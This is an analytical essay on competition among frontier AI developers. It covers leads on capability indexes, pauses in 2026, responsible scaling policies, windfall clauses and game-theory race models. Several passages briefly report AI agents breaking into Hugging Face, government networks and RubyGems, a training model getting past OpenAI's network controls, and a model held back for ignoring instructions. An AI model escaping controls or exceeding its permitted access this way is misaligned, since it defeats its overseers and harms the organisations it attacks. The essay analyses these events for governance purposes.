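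The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fits the warning. In each case, people who feared that others would develop AI badly entered the race and gave those others another competitor. But nobody knows how Google would have behaved without OpenAI, and the founders' fears may have been justified. If firms really are in a prisoner's dilemma, describing rivals more kindly will not stop them racing, and a firm that believes those descriptions will fall behind. The warning is a good reason to avoid calling a rival ruthless without evidence, but it doesn't justify assuming that the rival is trustworthy.

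### Trust in statements, but not yet in restraint

By December 2026, the developers had more reason to believe one another's statements about their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had checked some of each other's released models, and METR had compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones and published how they differed. This trust was partial. It was stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose embedded assessors had only just started work, and it hardly extended to SpaceXAI.

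Frontier developers have little trust in one another's motives. Musk still accuses Altman of stealing a charity, and civility on one Saturday in September doesn't outweigh ten years of evidence that the leaders of these companies suspect one another.

Above all, the firms lack a reason to expect restraint from one another. The assessors at OpenAI are studying whether its models are aligned and whether its safeguards work, but this doesn't show whether the company is slowing down. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic is more relevant, but the firms have not agreed on a pace, so METR had nothing to compare Anthropic's speed with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed an industry standards body, according to Business Today. Such a body could define a common pace.

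METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it had similar access at each, it could check whether they were keeping to a limit. That would not require Altman and Amodei to trust each other any more than they do now.

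## What does a firm lose by slowing down alone?

Even if METR could confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping to a common pace, each would still worry about a third firm that did not. No company publishes its exposure (what it would lose by holding back alone) or its advantage (what it would gain by pressing ahead alone). But there is evidence about how quickly leads disappear, how easily customers leave and what happened to firms that paused.

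### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on it for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median model had led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for just over three months.

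These short stays in first place suggest that a firm can easily lose the lead by pausing alone. A developer that is seven weeks ahead loses first place if it stops for two months and its rivals continue. But the short stays also suggest that the loss is temporary, because only a handful of firms compete for first place. Most of the changes must therefore have returned a former leader to first place or replaced a firm's best model with its own newer one.

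Firms also gain less by breaking a slowdown when leads are short. A firm that does so can expect to be ahead for only weeks, which is a small reward for starting a race. This would change if a small lead began to grow by itself, for example because the leader's models did much of its research.

Seven weeks probably understates how long a firm leads, because the count restarts when a firm replaces its own top model. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a firm's unreleased models may be further ahead or behind.

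### How close the followers are

If every leading firm stopped, customers could fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap is 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and has widened slightly since October 2025.

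The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on one test of visual reasoning. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. The post also warns that tests could overstate the gap, because the outside companies that run open models for testers may make them perform worse.

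This lag limits what American developers could do together as well as alone. Z.ai and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest open models, are Chinese. Amodei wrote in a September essay, quoted by Berkowitz, that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian regimes. If open models are a fair guide to that lead, the limit is between four and eight months. Chinese developers may have better unreleased models, which would shorten the limit.

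### Would customers wait?

In the latest quarter covered by Anthropic's share prospectus, more than 80% of its revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers tend to move to the newest Claude when one comes out, and many would presumably have kept paying for the old one if nothing newer had been available, so a six-month pause wouldn't necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue. The loss would depend on how many customers went to a rival instead.

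Some customers can leave easily. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither has a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models rose from 13% of text traffic in April 2026 to more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, according to Yeni Şafak. Developers seem to move cheap, high-volume work to open models within months but keep paying for a better model where quality matters. A leader that paused would risk losing this second, more valuable kind of business.

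Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of what a firm loses by falling behind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says the company struggled against OpenAI in those months because its models were less good in practice. Its revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, but revenue still rose by about $5 billion to $16.8 billion. In a market growing this fast, a firm can fall behind for three months and still increase its sales.

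A firm that slows down alone may have to charge less. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. Part of the loss from falling behind may therefore appear in a firm's profits before it appears in its sales.

### Investors and fixed bills

Anthropic has agreed to pay cloud companies around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year. Customers pay mainly for what they use, while much of the computing bill is fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* says that slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, so the danger of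 a long pause goes beyond the lost sales.

The company could afford a short pause. At the end of June 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those contracts for at least two years. Its founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters after the listing. Unhappy shareholders could sell their shares and lower the price, but they could not vote to end a pause.

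Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Companies have legal reasons to list every plausible risk when they sell shares, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the loss would be. The business plan is better evidence. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic plans to have its models improve their successors and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will consider lost time very damaging.

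Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He evidently expected public shareholders to make delay harder. But according to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI is waiting until 2027 because it wants to see how the market receives Anthropic first.

### What the firms' own rules allow

A firm that fears being overtaken will avoid any promise that could force it to stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic came close to making such a promise in 2023. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outran its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

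Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise in February. It recommends safety measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy also acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic was responding to a risk it expected.

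Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) ties some promises to what competitors do. It lists three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
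| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to delay when it would lose little by doing so, because no competitor is close behind, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor is careful. It does not commit to delaying in a close race where one competitor is careless, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

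Delaying also shrinks the lead on which Anthropic's promise to delay depends. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so if Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor that kept going, the promise would bind it for less than three months. Most leads on Epoch's index have been much shorter than that.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, if the company can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are.

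OpenAI's clause is narrower because it requires a confirmed act by a rival, whereas Anthropic's promise can end when Anthropic changes its mind about its lead. But OpenAI's clause still lets it weaken its safeguards substantially. If a rival's precautions rated 20 on some scale and OpenAI's rated 80, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk offers only partial protection, since a very dangerous rival system raises the existing risk and makes OpenAI's addition look small. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

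Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. These statements show that firms feel vulnerable to competitors, but they also give firms an excuse to avoid making sacrifices. Anthropic's easing of its restrictions was also a smaller change than it looked. An Anthropic employee writes in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy already said the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

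### What happened when firms paused

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times, though no agreement required it. The last column compares each training delay with the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, which is seven weeks.

| Firm | What stopped | Length | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | 2 weeks | 29% |
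| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 22% |
| OpenAI, from late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | – |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 86% |

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it found signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Tighter security caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

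The September pause followed another escape, in which a model in training got past OpenAI's network controls, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

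OpenAI stopped training twice in the third quarter but still seems to have gained on Anthropic, a close rival. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, soon after the August pause, and Mowshowitz counts Astra's quality among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter.

OpenAI's position had worsened by late October. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, while OpenAI's training was stopped. Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI's next releases. The 11-day pause can hardly explain Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic must have built Opus 5.5 before the pause began.

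OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is a more likely cause of its fall in rank. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a firm lost its rank by showing restraint. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the model had done badly in safety evaluations, and customers may not want a model that ignores its instructions. Releasing it might have hurt OpenAI's sales more than waiting did.

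Anthropic's delay is harder to judge because it affects a model that the company had not yet trained, so any loss of rank or revenue would appear only in 2027. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace development on its own, but it did within weeks.

### Why these pauses are weak experiments

A good experiment would choose at random which firms paused. OpenAI chose when to pause, and in August it had a strong new model almost ready to sell. A firm in that position can stop training without losing much, while a firm whose next model is late may not dare to. The incidents that led to the pauses could also have put customers off whether or not OpenAI paused.

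Prices fell during the same months, and Anthropic had security failures of its own. Mowshowitz also mentions complaints about how one Anthropic model retains customers' data, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Any of these could have affected revenue more than the two weeks without training did.

OpenAI also kept selling its existing models during the pauses. The loss from a training pause appears when the next model arrives late, and by then many other things have changed. OpenAI's lasting changes may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter safety requirements slow its releases.

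### From two weeks to a year

A firm that is seven weeks ahead keeps first place if it pauses for two weeks, but not if it pauses for a year while the others keep their pace. A year is more than seven times the median stay at the top and three times the average lag of open models. A firm that started such a pause four months ahead of the best open model would end it eight months behind.

Few customers would change supplier over an 11-day pause, which they may not notice, but a company choosing its AI supplier for next year would avoid one that had announced a year without new models. Anthropic would owe its cloud providers tens of billions of dollars during that year whether or not it used their machines for training. And if better models speed up research, the paused firm would fall behind the firms that continued at an increasing rate.

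A firm may need much more trust in its rival to justify a long pause than a short one. Suppose a firm gains 1 from a two-week pause if its rival joins and loses 0.25 if it pauses alone. It should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to join. If a year's pause would bring a gain of 4 or a loss of 12, the firm should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to join.

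A firm could reduce this exposure by pausing for two weeks at a time and extending the pause only if its rivals had matched the last two weeks. It would then risk 0.25 at each step instead of 12 at once. This would work only if the firm could find out within two weeks whether its rivals had really stopped. Short pauses would also suit some kinds of safety work better than others. OpenAI needed less than two weeks to test and repair its research systems in September, but a year-long research project is hard to plan if the pause might end after any two-week period.

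## Do rival firms gain and lose together?

A firm that slows down and loses its lead suffers less if it benefits from the winner's success. A firm has more to gain from an agreement that makes everyone careful if a rival's accident would harm it too. Askell and colleagues describe five factors that they think favour cooperation. Two of these, shared upside and shared downside, therefore depend partly on how far one firm's success or failure spreads to the others.

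### A promise to give away the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by AI firms to donate a large part of any extreme profits. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, 2020) turned it into a detailed policy that applies only when a firm's profits exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs a firm little when it signs.

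The proposal was meant to spread the gains from AI, but Bova and colleagues show that it could also make a race safer. They add it to the 2013 model, in which enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm minds a rival's safe victory. The winner now donates a share τ of the prize. Firms also have a "donation enmity", written here as *w*. It is 0 if they value the donated money as highly as winning it themselves, and 1 if they think it does no more good than a disaster. The clause changes enmity to

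*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*w*).

The donated money is worth the same to the winner and the loser, so firms compete only for what the winner keeps. As before, the leader's safety level is its capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a gap of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4, the formulas give these results:

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
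|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 46% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best with a pledge of 71%, which is just enough to make complete safety stable. A larger pledge gives away more money without making anyone safer.

### When the promise fails

If firms despise the causes that would receive the money (a donation enmity of 1), the clause leaves effective enmity unchanged and only takes away part of the winner's prize. The leader gains from joining a clause only if donation enmity is below 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. That limit is 0.71 when *s* is 0.4 and 0.91 when *s* is 0.1, so firms accept causes they like less when the race is more dangerous.

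Every rival also has to join. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should not bind any firm until all have signed, which protects the first to sign but lets a single firm block the arrangement. Firms must also believe that the winner will pay, but a company with profits this large might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

Bova and colleagues argue that firms which join before they know who is ahead will rarely want to leave later, but their own formulas suggest that leaders often would. In their main example, two firms have capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.5. If both pledge the whole prize and donation enmity is 0.4, each expects a payoff of 0.60, compared with 0.58 without a clause. But once the firms learn their positions, the leader would do better without the clause whenever its lead is above 0.3, which happens 72% of the time. A smaller pledge would suit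 more leaders, but any pledge hurts a leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe without one, which happens 56% of the time, so the clause would have to be hard to leave.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced something similar but much smaller. It will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund, the founders' promise to donate 80% of their shares, and a scheme that matches employees' donations together commit about 20% of the company to public purposes. A non-profit foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, though OpenAI has dropped an earlier cap on investors' profits.

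These holdings are close to the 20% row in the table, where the leader's safety rises only from 40% to 46%. Even that increase requires each firm to value the other's causes. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give the shares directly to the public instead.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, which could end the race between them. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

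In the 2013 model, a follower that kept this promise would have an enmity of zero. It would never reduce safety to overtake the leader, so the leader could choose complete safety no matter how small its lead. But the leader would have to know that the promise applied to it, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious.

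It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat it. He says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, because the new document does not withdraw the promise and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But in its policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) names the new principles as its guide, so a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

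OpenAI may also consider the promise out of date, since no rival can reach AGI first if OpenAI already has. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "for me personally, I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman told staff in October that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. At the same meeting he described a "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, which would merge the leading laboratories into one organisation. Its members would no longer compete with one another. Altman seems to prefer an international inspectorate, and OpenAI intends to decide within a year which plan to support, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por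 la IA podría terminar con* (2026).

### Companies that own part of a rival

Some companies already profit when a competitor does well. After Anthropic's November share sale, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD were among seven technology companies buying $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

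Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. In late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*.

Google's stake in Anthropic reduces their rivalry only slightly. If Anthropic takes a customer worth $100 in profit to either company, Google gets back about $14 through its shares. In the 2013 model, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the stake lets Anthropic raise its safety from 20% to 23% when it is ahead of Google. When Google is ahead, the stake makes no difference, because Anthropic is then the follower and has no comparable stake in Google.

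Google also earns money by selling Claude through its cloud service. Cloud sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar from these sales in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Google therefore gains more from Anthropic's success than it would from its 13.7% stake alone.

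But these ties are mainly a hedge. Google's stake in Anthropic is worth only about 4% of its parent company's market value. Neither Google's nor Amazon's shares carry votes, so the two companies can't use them to make Anthropic slow down. They might not want it to slow down, since investors profit from its growth and chip makers sell more when every developer is expanding. Microsoft can profit whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins, but that doesn't give either developer a stake in the other's success, and the developers decide how fast to go.

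The same ties can make a developer more vulnerable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that depending on a few suppliers "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and harm its access to computing power. A developer may trust a rival less when that rival controls the machines the developer needs.

### Why a shared loss may not make firms careful

A firm that owns part of a rival shares its losses as well as its gains. If an accident cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Google's stake would lose about $13 billion and Amazon's about $14 billion, at the prices expected in November. OpenAI would lose nothing directly and might gain customers.

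It seems natural that a firm would be more careful if accidents hurt everyone, but this isn't necessarily so. In the earlier assurance game, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 4, 0, 3 and 2, and the trust threshold was two thirds. Suppose each careless firm now expects to lose 1 from its own accidents, and each accident also affects its rival. If the effects simply add up, the payoffs become:

| Expected effect on the rival | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust threshold | Gain from mutual care (*a* − *d*) |
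|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 | One third | 4 |
| None | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | One third | 3 |
| Gains 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | One third | 2.5 |

The loss that a careless firm causes itself halves the trust threshold. The harm it does to its rival leaves the threshold unchanged, because the rival can't escape that harm by being careful. A lower *d* favours cooperation, as Askell and colleagues argue, but only if *b* does not fall by the same amount.

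A shared loss does make an agreement more valuable and a return to racing worse. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could last only if the chance of another round was above one half. If each firm's carelessness also reduced its rival's payoff by 1 each round, a chance above one third would be enough.

### Who paid for the July attack

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI faced most of the visible consequences among AI developers. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, it paused training, added monitoring, and began writing a "safety case" (an argument that a system is safe enough) before each major reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable.

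Harm to other developers is harder to find. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The White House Accord applies to six companies, but it is voluntary. The News International reported that a White House task force has begun work on rules for reporting breaches and rogue models, but Axios found no new laws by late November.

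Even these measures cannot all be attributed to one attack. AI agents also broke into Australian government networks and the software repository RubyGems in 2026, according to Infobae.

Investors also still wanted to invest in AI companies. Four months after the attack, Anthropic offered shares at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, and Asianet Newsable reported talk that investors wanted more shares than were on sale. In September the company had hoped for a valuation of about $2 trillion, but a wider fall in technology shares could explain the difference.

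A clearer case of rival firms losing together came in June, before the attack. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of the same worries about cyberattacks that had blocked Anthropic's Fable earlier that month. Officials approved early customers one at a time, and Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

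Such a delay reduces both firms' sales but hardly changes which of them is ahead. For this reason, firms in Gan's model accept a common rule far more readily than a delay that affects only them. A developer that wants a common rule may welcome one that follows a rival's accident, so the prospect of regulation is a weaker deterrent than it first appears.

### Which accidents hurt a whole industry

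In other industries, some accidents have helped the rivals of the firm responsible and others have hurt them. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded that model. Airbus kept delivering planes and overtook Boeing in 2019. But after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors and decided to phase out the rest, although none of them had failed. Nuclear operators therefore have good reason to police one another, as American operators have done since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

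The public blamed Boeing for the crashes, but many Germans blamed nuclear power itself for Fukushima. Ordinary AI accidents are more like the Boeing case, since customers who leave a faulty product usually go to a rival. Han and colleagues' race model suits such accidents better than the 2013 model, because in it a setback destroys only the unsafe firm's gains.

Models in which everyone loses, like the 2013 one, suit catastrophes and accidents that lead to a ban on the technology. The July attack was not close to being a catastrophe or leading to a ban. Rules short of a ban would also affect firms unequally, since a company that already monitors its agents closely could comply more cheaply than one that does not.

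Applying the 2013 model to ordinary accidents makes a race look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the follower gains *v* if the leader's system fails, because it takes over the leader's customers. It then has less reason to overtake, and the leader's highest stable safety level rises from Δ/*e* to

(Δ + *v*) / (*e* + *v*),

where Δ is the gap between them. With a gap of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a *v* of 0.3, the leader's safety is about 63% instead of 40%. In a catastrophe that ruins both firms, *v* is zero and the leader's safety is 40% again.

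## What if developers disagree about the risk?

A shared loss restrains only the firms that expect it. If one developer thinks a catastrophe is likely and another thinks it is far-fetched, they are in effect playing different games, even if the same accident would ruin both.

Askell and colleagues describe how disagreement about the risk makes a race harder to stop. The less cautious firm sees little harm in cutting corners while its rival is careful. The cautious firm expects this and trusts its rival less. It also expects more damage if the less cautious firm gets ahead, so it has two reasons to speed up.

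### One optimist is enough

In the earlier game, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a disaster is worth −90. Suppose an optimistic firm puts the chance of losing control of an AI at 5% and a cautious firm puts it at 20%, whoever builds it.

| | Optimist's payoff | Cautious firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

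The optimistic firm does best by building, regardless of what its rival does. The cautious firm would hold back if the optimistic firm did, but it knows the other won't, so it builds too. Both then do worse than if neither had built, each by its own estimate.

Even two cautious firms can both build if they misjudge each other. With these payoffs, a cautious firm holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to hold back too. If each sees only a 40% chance that the other shares its fears, both will build.

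Askell and colleagues want developers to make their shared concerns widely known. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the statement didn't specify a probability or a point at which anyone should stop, so each signatory learned little from it about what the others would do.

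### Who sets the pace

In the worked case from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 races regardless of what its rival does. A firm that believes it is 1.2 would slow down if it were ahead, even against a rival that never slows. These differing beliefs are only an illustration, because the model assumes that both firms know the true hazard.

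Suppose the cautious firm is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. By its own estimate, slowing down until the optimist catches up raises its payoff from 0.313 to 0.322. Once the two are level, slowing down no longer makes it safer, because the danger depends on the most advanced system and the optimist will push that past the threshold by itself. The cautious firm's payoff is then 0.238 if it stays behind at the threshold and 0.313 if it races. Racing would still have the higher payoff if the firm thought the hazard was ten times as high.

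The most optimistic firm sets the pace once it has caught up with its rivals. The more firms there are, the more likely it is that at least one is too optimistic. If each firm has a 20% chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to race, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two firms and 67% with five. These figures assume independent errors, but developers who read the same research probably make similar mistakes.

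When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the action happens. Nick Bostrom and two other philosophers called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. They suggested that each member should give weight to the others' judgement. A developer that learns it is the only one willing to continue should suspect that it has underestimated the risk.

### The Saviour's Trap

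A cautious firm may also race because it thinks that it is safer than its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, calls this the "Saviour's Trap". It uses the payoffs of the "suicide region" from earlier, with a prize *V* for the winner alone, a cost *I* of going first and a loss *D* for both if the AGI fails. A firm that gives its own system a chance *q* of being safe, and its rival's a lower chance *q*ᵣ, gains this much by going first:

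*qV* − *I* + *D*(*q* − *q*ᵣ).

The last term is the "saviour premium", the harm the firm expects to prevent by keeping its rival from going first. When both systems are equally safe, the premium is zero and the size of the disaster has no effect on who wants to lead. When the firm thinks its own system is safer, a worse disaster makes it more eager to lead.

With a cost of 30 and an even chance that its own system is safe, a firm that considers its rival's system equally safe wants to go first if the prize is above 60. If it thinks the rival's system is only 40% likely to be safe and a disaster would cost 200, the threshold falls to 20. If a disaster would cost 400, the firm wants to go first even if the prize is worth nothing. Dividing the prize equally would normally remove the reason to go first, but this firm would still want to.

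Two firms can each believe that they would develop AI more safely than the other, though at most one can be right. Even that firm may lose its advantage by hurrying. The model assumes that safety improves with research time *t* according to 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which a firm learns to make its system safe. Suppose a rival would deploy after 12 months and the cautious firm learns 20% faster. The cautious firm's system is then as safe after 10 months as the rival's would be after 12. If the cautious firm has to deploy before 10 months to win, it makes a disaster more likely than if it had let its rival win.

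The model leaves out the option a cautious firm should like best, which is for both firms to wait. It therefore explains why a firm would want to go first if someone is going to deploy anyway, but it doesn't show that anyone has to deploy. The paper names Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of this motive, who have all justified their companies' speed partly by the danger of leaving AI to others. The argument is also convenient for any company that wants to race for profit.

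### What the leaders say

The heads of the main developers disagree about how likely a disaster is and also about what the disaster would be.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% chance of "annihilation" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | No number, but the risk is not negligible |
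| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2025, a Federal Reserve conference | No number; fears misuse by an adversary, loss of control and growing dependence on AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025, an Axios event | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Chen Deli, senior researcher at DeepSeek | November 2025, a conference in Wuzhen | AI could take over most human work within 20 years |
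| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | August 2026, an essay and interview | Too much control in one place worries him most |

These statements are hard to compare. A future that goes "really, really badly" could include much more than extinction, and Chen was talking about jobs. A stated probability is also weak evidence of how a company acts. Musk's figure is close to Amodei's, but his company has let outside evaluators see much less of its work than Anthropic has.

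A leader's willingness to pause if others did may be more informative than their estimate of the risk. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's reply that he would prefer that. These are the preferences of an assurance game, although Hassabis has never published a probability like Amodei's.

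The largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Amodei and Musk therefore sound more worried than the typical researcher, though Amodei was describing a broader outcome. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, the point where the game above changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. If these researchers ran the companies, they too would disagree about which game they were playing. The survey is also three years old, so it doesn't capture how the incidents of 2026 changed their minds.

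### Zuckerberg's case against a joint slowdown

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about more than the size of one risk. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports his view that delaying American models "even by a month" could add significant risk by letting foreign models get ahead. If the main danger is that one company or government controls AI, a slowdown could increase that danger. More evidence that AI systems are hard to control would then not be enough to persuade him, because he would weigh it against the danger he sees in delay.

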